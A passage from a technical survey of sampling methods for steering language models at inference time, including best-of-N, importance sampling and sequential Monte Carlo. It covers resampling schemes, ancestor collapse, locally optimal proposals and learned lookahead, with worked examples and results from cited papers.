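Pass-or-fail rewards are simpler. When the target is the base model conditioned on success, and success has probability p, every successful text has the same ratio, 1/p. The ratio therefore doesn't fluctuate under the target, D is log(1/p), and the estimate of p becomes accurate once N is much larger than 1/p, whatever the length of the text. If at least one of the N texts succeeds, the decoder returns an exact sample from the target, so the total variation distance between its output and the target is exactly the probability that all N fail, (1−p)^N. With p at 0.1%, this distance is 0.37 after 1,000 draws and 0.01 after 4,600.

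More samples are needed when the target itself rarely produces the event of interest, such as a harmful answer that a steered model gives once in a thousand times. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number needed to estimate that frequency to within a small percentage of its value depends on the divergence from the base model to the target conditioned on the event. If the harmful texts have typical values of log ρ, conditioning adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the divergence and multiplies the required number of samples by a thousand. A sample size that makes a decoder accurate enough for ordinary use can therefore be far too small to estimate how often its rare failures occur.

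### How far best-of-N can move the model

Because no text can become more than N times as probable as under the base model, any method that selects from N complete texts has a KL divergence from the base model of at most log N. Best-of-N comes within about one nat of this limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the bound that the previous section used for blocks:

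KL(best-of-N‖π_ref) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

Earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value. It is exact in an idealised case where every text has a different reward and a negligible probability. Let u be the fraction of base-model texts that score no higher than a given text, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for texts drawn from the base model. The highest of N independent values of u has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of best-of-N's probability to the base model's. For the winning text, E[log u] is −1/N, so the average logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N−1)·E[log u] = log N − (N−1)/N.

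The formula overstates the divergence when the same text can appear more than once among the N draws. If no text has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the overstatement by 2N(N−1)δ, which is tiny for most long texts. But if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 12.8 for a million, and each doubling of N adds at most 0.69. In the 500-token example, best-of-N needs at least 64,000 samples to move as far from the base model as the target is. Even then, its output distribution differs from the target. With a reward that counts "a"s, about 90% of its outputs would contain between 294 and 303 of them, while about 90% of the target's texts contain between 282 and 318.

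A small N can nevertheless raise the reward considerably. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N texts beats a fresh text from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 94% for N = 16 and 99.9% for N = 1,000. Near these limits, extra samples can barely improve the win rate but continue to move the output distribution away from the base model. They conclude that fewer than 1,000 samples can give very good trade-offs between win rate and distance from the base model, assuming the reward measures what people want.

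### Why long texts are usually harder

The KL divergence D of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over prefixes drawn from the target. If the target differs from the base model by a similar amount at each step, D grows in proportion to length and exp(D) grows exponentially. In the "a" and "b" example, exp(D) is about 7.5 for 100 tokens, 24,000 for 500 and 560 million for 1,000.

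Chi-square grows in the same way. When the step ratios are independent and identically distributed under the base model, 1+χ² for the whole sequence is its one-step value raised to the power H, so even a small mismatch at each step makes the variance of the weights very large. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem in fields ranging from molecular simulation to language-model post-training.

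But length need not matter if the target only changes a few choices. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" 5% of the time under the base model and 95% of the time under the target, and the rest of the answer has the same distribution under both, given the first word. Then D is 2.65 nats and sequence-level coverage is 19, however long the answer is.

D also stays small when the reward is small relative to β. If the whole-text reward lies between 0 and R, and the reward factor is exp(r/β), then no text's ratio can exceed exp(R/β), and D is at most R/β. With R = β, coverage is at most 2.72 for text of any length. The 500-token example can exceed this limit because its reward adds up over tokens and can reach about 203β.

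Chatterjee and Diaconis give an intermediate case, in which paths cross an n-by-n grid by moving only up or to the right. The target makes every complete path equally likely. The proposal tosses a fair coin at each step until the path reaches the top or right edge of the grid, after which the remaining moves are forced. The number of samples required is of the order of √n. For n = 10,000, each path has 20,000 steps, but exp(D) is only about 44, because the coin tosses already give nearly the right distribution except at the end of the path.

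For pass-or-fail tasks, the number of complete samples needed depends on how quickly p, the base model's chance of success, falls as the task gets harder. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the base model gets each right half the time, p is about one in a thousand. With twenty such steps, it is about one in a million. Adding explanation that doesn't affect the steps makes the text longer without changing p.

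### A lower bound for any decoder with uninformative scores

So far the decoder has scored only finished texts, and letting it score prefixes too does not necessarily help. Zhu and Lu consider decoders that can sample next steps from the base model and look up V̂ at any prefix, but must return a text they have generated step by step. The only restriction on V̂ is that one more step can multiply or divide it by at most L. They prove that any decoder that always achieves a total variation distance of 1/3 or less under this restriction must take time of order L^(2H/3) or more in the worst case.

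The proof uses a target that favors texts beginning with a secret prefix. In an example with L = 2 and H = 30, the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability. V̂ stays at 1 for the first 20 steps, whatever the decoder writes. At each of the last ten steps, V̂ doubles if the text began with the secret 20-token prefix and halves otherwise. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible prefixes, but texts that begin with the secret one have just over half of the target's probability.

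A decoder within 1/3 of the target must therefore produce the secret prefix with probability greater than 1/6. The scores contain no information about the prefix before step 21, so the decoder can only search by trying prefixes, and it must try at least 175,000 of them. This is the special-text example with prefixes in place of texts, and exp(D) is again only about 500.

This bound applies to resampling, beam search and backtracking (deleting recent steps and trying others), because none of them can get information that is not in the scores. But it is a worst-case result, and the V̂ in the proof is a very poor estimate of V*. The exact value function would score the secret prefix higher than the alternatives from its first token onwards, and a decoder guided by it would sample correctly in a single pass.

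## What does resampling repair, and what does it cost?

Importance sampling uses most of its computation on texts whose weights became negligible long before the last token. Resampling redirects that computation to prefixes whose weights are still significant, but it also makes the finished texts share much of their wording.

### How the weights spread

Without resampling, a particle's weight after t steps is the product of its t step weights, so its log weight is a sum of t terms. If the steps are roughly independent, the variance of that sum grows in proportion to t. A difference between log weights corresponds to a ratio between weights, so a few particles soon outweigh all the others.

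In this example, a base model writes "a" or "b" with equal probability, and the target writes "a" with probability 0.75 at every step. With the base model as proposal and the exact value function as score, each "a" multiplies the weight by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each "b" multiplies it by 0.5. Four particles write three letters each, and at each step two of them write "a", which is the average under the base model.

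| Text | Weight after 1 letter | After 2 | After 3 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 67.5% |
| aba | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 22.5% |
| bab | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 7.5% |
| bbb | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5% |

The squares of the final shares add up to 0.5125, so the effective sample size is 1/0.5125, or 1.95, down from 3.2 after one letter and 2.56 after two. One of the four particles already has two thirds of the weight, even though none has been especially lucky or unlucky.

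The weights degenerate more slowly in the previous section's 500-token example, where the target raises the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.6. The step weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the standard deviation of the log weight is 2.0 after 100 tokens and 4.5 after 500. A particle one standard deviation above the mean log weight has about 58 times the weight of a particle one below it after 100 tokens, and about 8,700 times after 500. In a large population, the effective sample size drops below half of N after 18 tokens.

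### What resampling does to the same population

The basic scheme, multinomial resampling, draws particles with replacement. For the four texts above, it makes on average 2.7 copies of "aaa", 0.9 of "aba", 0.3 of "bab" and 0.1 of "bbb". Every copy then has the same weight, so the effective sample size returns to 4.

Resampling makes the sample slightly worse at first, because it replaces each text's exact share with a whole number of copies and eliminates about two of the four distinct texts. It helps afterwards, because the weights are equal again and on average 2.7 of the next four letters extend "aaa", compared with only one without resampling.

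Resampling helps a great deal over a long text. In the 500-token example, with 32 particles resampled at every token, each position in the returned text independently contains "a" with probability 0.597, compared with 0.6 under the target. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.05, compared with at least 0.11 for two million complete texts without resampling. The example is favourable because the scores are exact, and other targets or poorer scores may need many more particles.

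### Ancestor collapse

When resampling copies a prefix, the copies can differ only in the tokens added afterwards. If we trace the final particles backwards, their lines of descent merge until a single ancestor remains, and all the texts are identical up to that point.

With equal weights and multinomial resampling, two particles have the same parent with probability 1/N. When the particles' ancestry is traced back to j distinct ancestors, there are j(j−1)/2 pairs, so the next merger is about 2N/(j(j−1)) steps further back. Adding these waits from j = N down to j = 2 gives 2N − 2 steps back to a single common ancestor. For 32 particles this is 62 steps, so after 500 resamplings all 32 texts share roughly their first 440 steps. The last merger accounts for about half of the total wait, so the point where the texts diverge varies widely between runs.

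Uneven weights speed up the merging. The probability that two particles have the same parent is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 divided by the effective sample size. For the four texts above, it is 0.51, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove that the average number of steps back to the particles' common ancestor has a bound that does not depend on the length of the run. They assume multinomial resampling at every step and step weights between √ε and 1/√ε for some positive ε, so the result does not cover constraints that set a weight to zero. For N particles, the bound is Δ₁·N·log N, where Δ₁ = 1 + 8/ε.

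A sampler that keeps every step of N particles, each H steps long, stores N·H steps. Their second theorem shows that the surviving paths contain on average at most H + Δ₂·N·log N distinct steps, where Δ₂ is another constant that does not depend on N or H. The H term accounts for the early steps that the paths share, and the other term for the steps near the end, where they branch. With equal weights, 32 particles and 500 steps, about 700 of the 16,000 generated steps survive.

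The constant Δ₁ grows as ε shrinks, which would put the common ancestor further back when weights may be more uneven. Jacob and colleagues consider this dependence unrealistic. They believe that lineages merge most slowly when the weights are equal, but they do not prove it. In their simulations of a plankton population, with up to 1,000 steps, the branches near the end did not grow with the length of the run.

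### Why a high effective sample size can mislead

Multinomial resampling always resets the effective sample size to N, however many texts it deletes, so the effective sample size doesn't show this loss. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss in terms of lineages, where a lineage is all the particles descended from one starting particle. A lineage with total weight w survives one multinomial resampling with probability 1 − (1−w)^N. If 16 particles of equal weight belong to 16 different lineages, 10.3 lineages survive on average, while the effective sample size is 16 both before and after.

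Counting the surviving lineages reveals this loss. But neither this count nor the effective sample size can detect good texts that no particle has reached, such as the special text among a million in the previous section. If the score is constant until the last step, the effective sample size stays at N until then, even when every particle will fail.

### One text or a varied set

Ancestor collapse matters little to someone who wants a single text. In the 500-token example, the 32 final texts share most of their tokens, but the distribution of the returned text is still within 0.05 of the target. This is because a different opening survives in each run.

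Suppose the target begins half of its answers with "Yes" and half with "No". After enough resamplings, all 32 texts from one run begin with the same word. That word is "Yes" in about half of the runs, so taking one text from each of many runs gives a fair sample. Estimating the share of "Yes" from a single run gives 0% or 100%. The same problem arises when one run is used to estimate how often a steered model gives harmful answers, or to collect different examples of them.

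Agreement among the particles also becomes a poor sign that an answer is right. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj et al., 2026) tested this on power sampling, where the target is the base probability raised to a power α and normalised, which is a π* with reward factor π_ref(y)^(α−1). Each confidence signal was scored by how often it ranked a correctly answered problem above an incorrectly answered one, where 0.5 is chance. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, agreement among 32 particles scored between 0.55 and 0.70 for four models, while the log-probability of the returned answer scored between 0.80 and 0.86.

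As α rose from 1.5 to 8 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the number of distinct answers per problem fell from 2.1 to 1.2, and the agreement score fell from 0.83 to 0.60. Resampling may not be the only cause, since a sharper target would reduce variety even among independent samples.

### Remedies that leave the target unchanged

A resampling scheme preserves the target if the total weight of a particle's copies equals, on average, the particle's weight before resampling. Any weighted average over the population then has the same expected value before and after resampling, as Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*. Schemes that meet this condition differ only in how much noise they add and how many lineages they delete.

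The common rule of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below N/2 meets the condition. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove that the estimate of Z stays unbiased even though the timing of resampling depends on the state of the population, provided the proposal can reach every text. In the 500-token example, the sampler would resample about every 18 tokens, or 28 times instead of 500. Each resampling merges more lines than it would if the sampler resampled at every token, because the weights have become less equal by then. Even so, the common ancestor of 32 particles would be roughly 550 tokens back instead of about 60. That is more than the length of the text, so the final texts may still have more than one opening.

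Systematic resampling reduces the noise in how many copies each particle gets. It lays the particles end to end on a line, giving each a length of N times its weight, then picks the particle at each of N evenly spaced points, starting from a random offset. A particle that should have 2.7 copies on average gets two or three, and one that should have 0.9 gets one copy 90% of the time and none otherwise. Under multinomial resampling, the second particle would get no copies 36% of the time. If all weights are equal, systematic resampling gives every particle exactly one copy.

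Chopthin (Gandy and Lau, 2016) limits how unequal the weights can be instead of making them all equal. It computes a cut-off from the current weights. It then either removes a particle below the cut-off or raises its weight to the cut-off, with probabilities that preserve the particle's average weight. It leaves particles somewhat above the cut-off unchanged and splits the heaviest into several lighter copies. With the usual setting, the largest weight afterwards is at most 5.83 times the smallest, which keeps the effective sample size at about N/2 or more in a large population.

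For the four texts above, the cut-off is 0.11. "aaa" splits into two or three copies, "aba" always survives, "bab" survives 68% of the time and "bbb" 23%. On average 2.9 distinct texts remain, compared with 2.3 under systematic resampling and 2.0 under multinomial. However, the weights remain uneven, so in the most likely outcome the effective sample size rises to 3.5 instead of 4.

Ahmadi and colleagues compared chopthin with systematic resampling on three Qwen models and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They used 32 particles and a target proportional to the square of the base probability, and checked every 64 tokens whether to resample. The share of problems with at least one correct text in the final population was higher with chopthin in 13 of the 15 settings.

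Chopthin brought no such gain when one text was drawn by weight. Its accuracy was higher than that of systematic resampling in seven settings, lower in six and equal in two, as expected from two schemes with the same target. With a majority vote over distinct texts, chopthin did better in nine settings and systematic resampling in four. The extra variety therefore helped mainly when the selection rule used the whole population.

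### Remedies that change the target

A weight floor raises very low weights before resampling. In their lineage experiments, Ahmadi and colleagues combine chopthin with a floor at 1/N of the largest weight. For the four texts above, such a floor would raise the combined share of "bab" and "bbb" from 10% to 27%. The population would then represent a different distribution, in which weak texts are more probable. With 16 particles, one application of the floor can move at most 48% of the total weight, and in their runs it moved about a tenth of that.

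They tested the combination on masked diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. The sampler generated 256 tokens for each of 16 particles, in blocks of 32, and checked whether to resample after each block. The weights came from the model's confidence in its own tokens. The results below are for LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

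| Resampling scheme | Surviving lineages, of 16 | Distinct final texts | Problems with at least one correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

With a second model, Dream-7B, multinomial resampling collapsed the lineages almost completely on the same problems, leaving 1.1 of 16 after at most eight resamplings. With equal weights, merging them all would take about 30 resamplings. Chopthin alone made almost no difference, and the share of problems with at least one correct text went from 78.5% to 77.3%. Adding the floor preserved 4.4 lineages and raised that share to 89.9%. The whole gain on this benchmark therefore came from the floor, which changes the target.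 That change may do little harm here, because the original target favours confident texts, whether or not they are correct.

When a separate reward model chose the final answer, chopthin with the floor was more accurate than multinomial resampling in 11 of 12 comparisons across models, benchmarks and types of guidance. The 95% interval for the difference included zero in six of the 12. Multinomial resampling did better when the final answer was the text in which the model was most confident, since the floor is meant to keep texts with low confidence.

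Tempering flattens the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1 before resampling. Taking square roots raises the share of "bbb" from 2.5% to 9.2%. If the sampler then gives every copy the same weight, it changes the target. It can avoid this by weighting each copy in proportion to the square root of its parent's old weight, so that copies of "bbb" count for less and their average share returns to 2.5%.

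Entropic particle filtering tempers the weights without this compensation. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed it for process reward models that are overconfident early in a solution. Their paper, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, reports that on 128 problems from MATH500, such a model's scores after 1,000 tokens were consistently higher than the actual success rate of continuations from the same point. A particle filter that relies on these scores concentrates on a few solutions before there is good evidence for them.

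Their method divides each score by a temperature before exponentiating it. The temperature is N/ESS, the number of particles divided by the effective sample size, multiplied by the fraction of steps remaining. The method uses it only in the first half of the steps and only when the ESS is at most N/2, so the temperature is never below 1. For example, if 32 particles have an ESS of 4 a quarter of the way through, the temperature is 8 × 0.75 = 6. Two prefixes whose scores differ by 3 then have weights in a ratio of 1.6 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 without the temperature.

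Giannone and colleagues tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, using four Qwen models, between 2 and 32 particles, and a process reward model to choose the final answer. With all particle numbers weighted equally, the method was more accurate on average than ordinary particle filtering in six of eight settings. The largest gain was from 19.8% to 25.1%, among the Qwen2.5 models, and the two losses were below one percentage point. The averages suggest that the advantage is greatest with many particles, although the paper describes it as greatest with few. The method was more accurate in all eight settings when larger particle numbers were given more weight, but in only four when smaller ones were.

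The effect of tempering also depended on how long solutions could be. With Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 paper, tempering raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.9% when the limit was 12,000 tokens, but lowered it from 20.0% to 18.9% when the limit was 4,000. Delaying commitment appears to help most when there are tokens left to make use of the variety. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that tempering can soften overconfident scores but cannot correct scores that are consistently wrong.

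Rescaling the weights can leave the sampler with no fixed target distribution. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) weight each prefix by how certain the model is of its recent tokens. To stop one particle from taking all the weight, they subtract the population's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. A prefix's weight therefore depends on which other prefixes are present, and they call their weights heuristic. On the hardest quarter of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, 16 particles were still 6.1 points more accurate on average than 16 independent samples.

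### Independent texts without a population

All these remedies slow the merging of lineages. Markov chain moves, which rewrite parts of existing texts, can restore some variety afterwards. Another option is to generate each text separately, so that no two share an ancestor.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with rejection sampling at every step. The sampler accepts a next step from the base model with probability V̂(st)/M, where M is an upper limit on V̂. A single limit for all prefixes wastes many draws on prefixes whose values are far below it. The method instead learns a separate limit for each prefix, which the next step's value exceeds with a small average probability δ. The sampler always accepts steps above the limit, so the best steps are sampled slightly too rarely. A larger δ makes the sampler faster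 but less accurate.

In one test, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B was asked to write a story of three sentences beginning with A, B and C, with a third of the reward for each correct letter. Learned limits raised the average reward from 0.77 without guidance to 0.92, using 1.6 times as many model queries. Rejection sampling with one fixed limit also reached 0.92 but needed 12.6 times as many.

Accepting or rejecting one step at a time keeps the texts independent, but it produces the same distribution as token reweighting, with the same uncorrected errors in V̂. Madhow and colleagues bound the distance between this distribution and π* by the size of those errors. A fresh SMC run for each text, with enough particles, avoids both these errors and the shared openings, but it requires a whole population of particles for every text.

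## How much do a better proposal and lookahead help?

With the base model as proposal, SMC scores each next step only after drawing it, and resampling then discards many of those steps. A better proposal draws good steps more often. How much this helps depends on how much the steps the base model tends to draw differ from those that score highly, and on how informative the scores are about the rest of the text.

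### The locally optimal proposal

Token reweighting draws each next token from

q̂(t | s) = π_ref(t | s)·V̂(st) / A(s),

where A(s) is the average score one step ahead. SMC can use the same distribution as its proposal and keep the weight that token reweighting drops. For a general proposal q, the weight factors into

w = [A(s)/V̂(s)] · [q̂(t | s)/q(t | s)].

The first factor depends only on the prefix. The second depends on the step drawn, and under q it has mean 1 and variance χ²(q̂‖q), which is the proposal mismatch at s. The mismatch is zero only when q equals q̂, and the weight is then A(s)/V̂(s) whichever step is drawn. Zhao and colleagues prove that q̂ minimises the variance of the next weight, which makes it the locally optimal proposal.

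In the 500-token example, the target raises the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.6, so the base model's mismatch is 0.04 at every token. SMC with exact scores and 32 particles came within about 0.05 of the target. If the locally optimal proposal is used with the same scores, every weight is 1, so a single particle is an exact sample from the target.

The gain is much smaller when the scores are uninformative. In the two-letter example with the constant score, q̂ is the same as the base model until the last letter. Two particles end up 0.11 from the target with the locally optimal proposal and 0.21 from it with the base model. But the locally optimal proposal must compute the reward of both possible endings for each particle, which takes four reward evaluations in total. Four particles from the base model take the same number of evaluations and also end up 0.11 from the target.

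### Sampling without scoring every token

Computing q̂ requires a score for every possible next step, and vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues design their value network to score the whole vocabulary in one pass. The true reward may come from a separate model, so at the last token they use an approximation of the reward in the proposal and correct for it in the weight. Blocks are harder because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^80 possible blocks of 16, and no network can score them all.

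The step-by-step rejection sampling described earlier needs scores only for the steps it draws. For a constraint that permits or forbids each token, the expected number of draws is 1/A(s), where A(s) is the total probability of the permitted tokens. This equals exp(KL(q̂‖π_ref)), a one-step version of the exponential number of samples that importance sampling needs. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of 2%, the sampler needs 50 draws on average.

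*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) reduces the number of tests by removing each rejected token from the pool, so that the sampler never tests it twice. SMC also needs the weight A(s), and to estimate it the sampler continues until a second acceptance. If it has rejected n tokens in total by then, and those rejected before the first acceptance had total probability ψ, the estimate is (1−ψ)/(n+1).

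Suppose one forbidden token has probability 0.98. The sampler rejects that token before the first acceptance 98% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.01. The estimate is 0.5 if the rejection comes between the two acceptances (1.96%) and 1 if there is no rejection (0.04%). The average estimate is 0.02, the correct value of A(s). Individual estimates can be far off, but SMC still targets the same distribution as long as they are unbiased and independent.

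On a pattern-matching task, this sampler usually tested only two or three tokens per step. It took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.9 seconds for testing the full vocabulary, and lost no accuracy.

### SMC with rejection sampling

Golowich and colleagues build rejection into the whole algorithm. To advance N prefixes by one step, their SMC with rejection sampling repeats the following until it has N new prefixes.

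1. It picks a prefix s uniformly at random from the current population.
2. It draws a next step t from the base model.
3. It adds st to the new population with probability V̂(st)/(η·V̂(s)), and otherwise discards it and picks a prefix again.

The constant η must be at least the largest possible V̂(st)/V̂(s), so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. An attempt from s succeeds with probability A(s)/(η·V̂(s)). Prefixes therefore gain descendants in proportion to the weight A(s)/V̂(s), although the algorithm never computes A(s). Accepted steps from s follow q̂. After the last step, the algorithm returns one of the N texts at random.

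Let π*_h be the target's distribution over prefixes of h steps, and let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref·V̂. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

(1/√N) · Σ_h √χ²(π*_h‖π̂_h),

with h running from 1 to H. For ordinary SMC, with the base model as proposal, their bound is

√(C_act/N) · (H + Σ_h √χ²(π*_h‖π̂_h)),

with h running from 1 to H−1. The new bound has no separate coverage term, and it is zero when V̂ is exact. Ordinary SMC can't match this. Even with exact values and a step-level coverage of 2, it needs a number of particles of order √H, because normalising the weights makes each particle's survival depend on the others.

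Here is what the two bounds guarantee for 100 steps, a step-level coverage of 2 and a distance of 0.1.

| χ² error of V̂ at each unfinished step | Particles, ordinary SMC | Particles, SMC with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 million | 9,800 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 million | 100 |
| 0 | 2.0 million | 1 |

These numbers are sufficient, but a real sampler may need far fewer. The comparison still shows that better scores greatly reduce the second bound and hardly change the first.

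Coverage still affects the running time, which is of order N·H·η. With exact values, η can be as low as C_act, and each accepted step takes η draws on average. In the 500-token example, η is 1.2, so one exact sample takes about 600 draws. Ordinary SMC with 32 particles made 16,000 draws, and its output was still 0.05 away from the target distribution. But if one step can multiply the value by 5,000, each accepted step takes about 5,000 draws.

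Rejection doesn't prevent ancestor collapse. The algorithm picks parents at random with replacement, so lineages merge even when V̂ is exact and all prefixes have equal weight. Rejection also doesn't remove the dependence on length when V̂ is wrong. Golowich and colleagues prove that any method that ignores later scores when choosing its current population needs more particles as H grows, though their lower bound grows more slowly than log H.

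### Proposals and scores in constrained generation

Experiments on constrained text can separate the effect of the proposal from that of the scores. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) puts grammar rules that take little compute into the proposal and checks that take more compute into the weights. These checks included running unfinished Python code on a test case and simulating a plan. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with ten particles for every method that uses weights. The data science task had no grammar rules.

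| Method | Goal inference | Molecule design | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Grammar in the proposal | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Grammar and its weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
| Expensive checks added | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Resampling added | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The grammar proposal contributed little in most of these tasks. The compute-heavy checks and resampling contributed more, because the checks found errors that grammar rules miss and resampling moved computation away from faulty prefixes early. In three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as the version without resampling while using a tenth as many particles.

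Lipkin and colleagues varied where the same constraint entered the sampler.

| Task | Proposal only, 1 text | Weights only, 10 particles | Proposal and weights, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON documents | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Goal inference | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Molecule design | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pattern matching | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Moving the constraint into the proposal helped most in pattern matching, where the check permits a prefix only if some valid completion exists, so a sampler that obeys it can't reach a dead end. But the score for this task measures only validity, so it would not show whether the sampler produced valid texts in the wrong proportions. In the other four tasks, the confidence intervals of the last two columns overlap. The five-particle sampler was slower than the ten-particle one in three of the five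 tasks, though Lipkin and colleagues found that its method gave higher accuracy for the same running time when they varied the number of particles.

Good scores can be enough without changing the proposal. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) steered small models to use grammatical constructions that a learner should practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". They drew every token from the base model and used short hand-written programs to reward partial sentences for early cues, such as the word "enjoy", and to check the full construction at the end. A model with 0.5 billion parameters went from using the right construction 58% of the time to 98%. Rewarding early cues is a simple form of lookahead, and it works well here partly because the base model already uses the constructions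 often.

### Where lookahead comes from

Few tasks come with cues as clear as the word "enjoy". The sampler must then learn V̂ or compute it while it writes.

Contrastive twist learning, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, minimises the KL divergence from π*_h to π̂_h, summed over all prefix lengths. Each training step raises V̂ on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes from π̂_h, and the two effects cancel when the distributions match. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a V̂ that is close to zero on prefixes the target often produces. Such errors are especially harmful because resampling would delete those prefixes before they received their reward.

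Texts from the target are hard to obtain. If a fraction p of the base model's texts succeed, rejection sampling takes 1/p attempts per text on average. SMC with the current V̂ takes less compute, but its samples are only approximate. When the target is defined by a label, such as a review's star rating, the base model can write a review and a classifier can draw a rating for it. The review is then an exact sample from the target for that rating, but this method produces few training examples for rare ratings.

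An exact sample from the target can also be used to test a sampler. The average logarithm of SMC's estimate of Z is at most log Z. If the sampler starts with one exact target text and keeps it through every resampling step, the average is at least log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the target. Zhao and colleagues used such bounds to compare samplers on generating undesirable outputs, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text.

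Regression on completed texts needs no samples from the target, but the final reward is a noisy label for a prefix. If a prefix succeeds with probability p, its 0-or-1 label has variance p(1−p), and when p is 1%, only about one label in a hundred is positive. The network reduces this noise by sharing information between similar prefixes, but it may give them similar values when their true values differ.

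Rollouts avoid training by completing each prefix M times during decoding and averaging the reward factors. For a pass-or-fail reward and a prefix that succeeds with probability p, the standard error of this average, relative to p, is √((1−p)/(pM)). With 16 rollouts, the relative error is 25% for a prefix that succeeds half the time. A prefix that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 1,600 rollouts for the same relative precision.

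The compute needed for rollouts rises quickly with text length because every rollout runs to the end of the text. With 32 particles, a 500-token text and eight rollouts per particle after every token, the rollouts generate about 32 million tokens, enough for 64,000 complete texts. Running them only after every 50 tokens reduces this to 576,000 tokens, or about 1,150 complete texts. Rollouts are therefore worthwhile only if they greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

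Noise in the rollouts doesn't change the final target if the sampler later divides by the same estimate V̂(s) it used earlier, unless that estimate is zero. If a prefix succeeds 10% of the time, all eight of its rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the sampler then permanently deletes it. Adding a small constant to every estimate prevents this.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) analyses SPS, a practical power-sampling version of this approach, as twisted SMC. SPS works in blocks and uses rollouts to estimate the optimal twist for only the k most probable candidates. Each of these shortcuts saves computation but moves the method away from exact sampling.

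### Learned lookahead for diffusion models

Several 2026 papers develop learned twists for diffusion models, which don't generate output from left to right. The twist plays the same role as in ordinary language models, but the results may not carry over to them.

In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), more rollouts per state consistently improved the reward, with both a base and a fine-tuned proposal, but increased the running time in proportion. The paper therefore trains a network to predict the average over rollouts in one pass.

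Training can fail early, when the current sampler is so far from the target that a few trajectories carry nearly all the weight. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far each update can move the sampler. The method raises the trajectory weights to a power between 0 and 1, fits the twist to the reweighted trajectories and repeats with the improved sampler. On text and image generation, it did better on the main objectives than other methods with the same inference budget, though there was a trade-off between quality and diversity.

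Even a proposal that samples every step exactly can need weights. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) study text diffusion models that must produce a fixed format. At each step, an existing decoder draws a complete valid text, keeps some of its tokens and masks the rest again. The model then updates its predictions given the kept tokens, which can raise or lower the probability of a valid completion. Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that this change biases the final distribution. They correct the bias by multiplying each particle's weight by the new probability divided by the old one, using quantities the decoder has already computed.

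### Continuations that the proposal misses

A better proposal can find steps that the base model rarely takes, provided V̂ identifies them. Suppose that from some prefix one particular step always leads to success but the base model takes it once in 10,000 draws, and that every other step leads to success with probability 1 in 10,000. The target then gives the special step probability 0.5. A population of 32 draws from the base model includes that step 0.3% of the time. With exact values, each draw from the locally optimal proposal takes it half the time.

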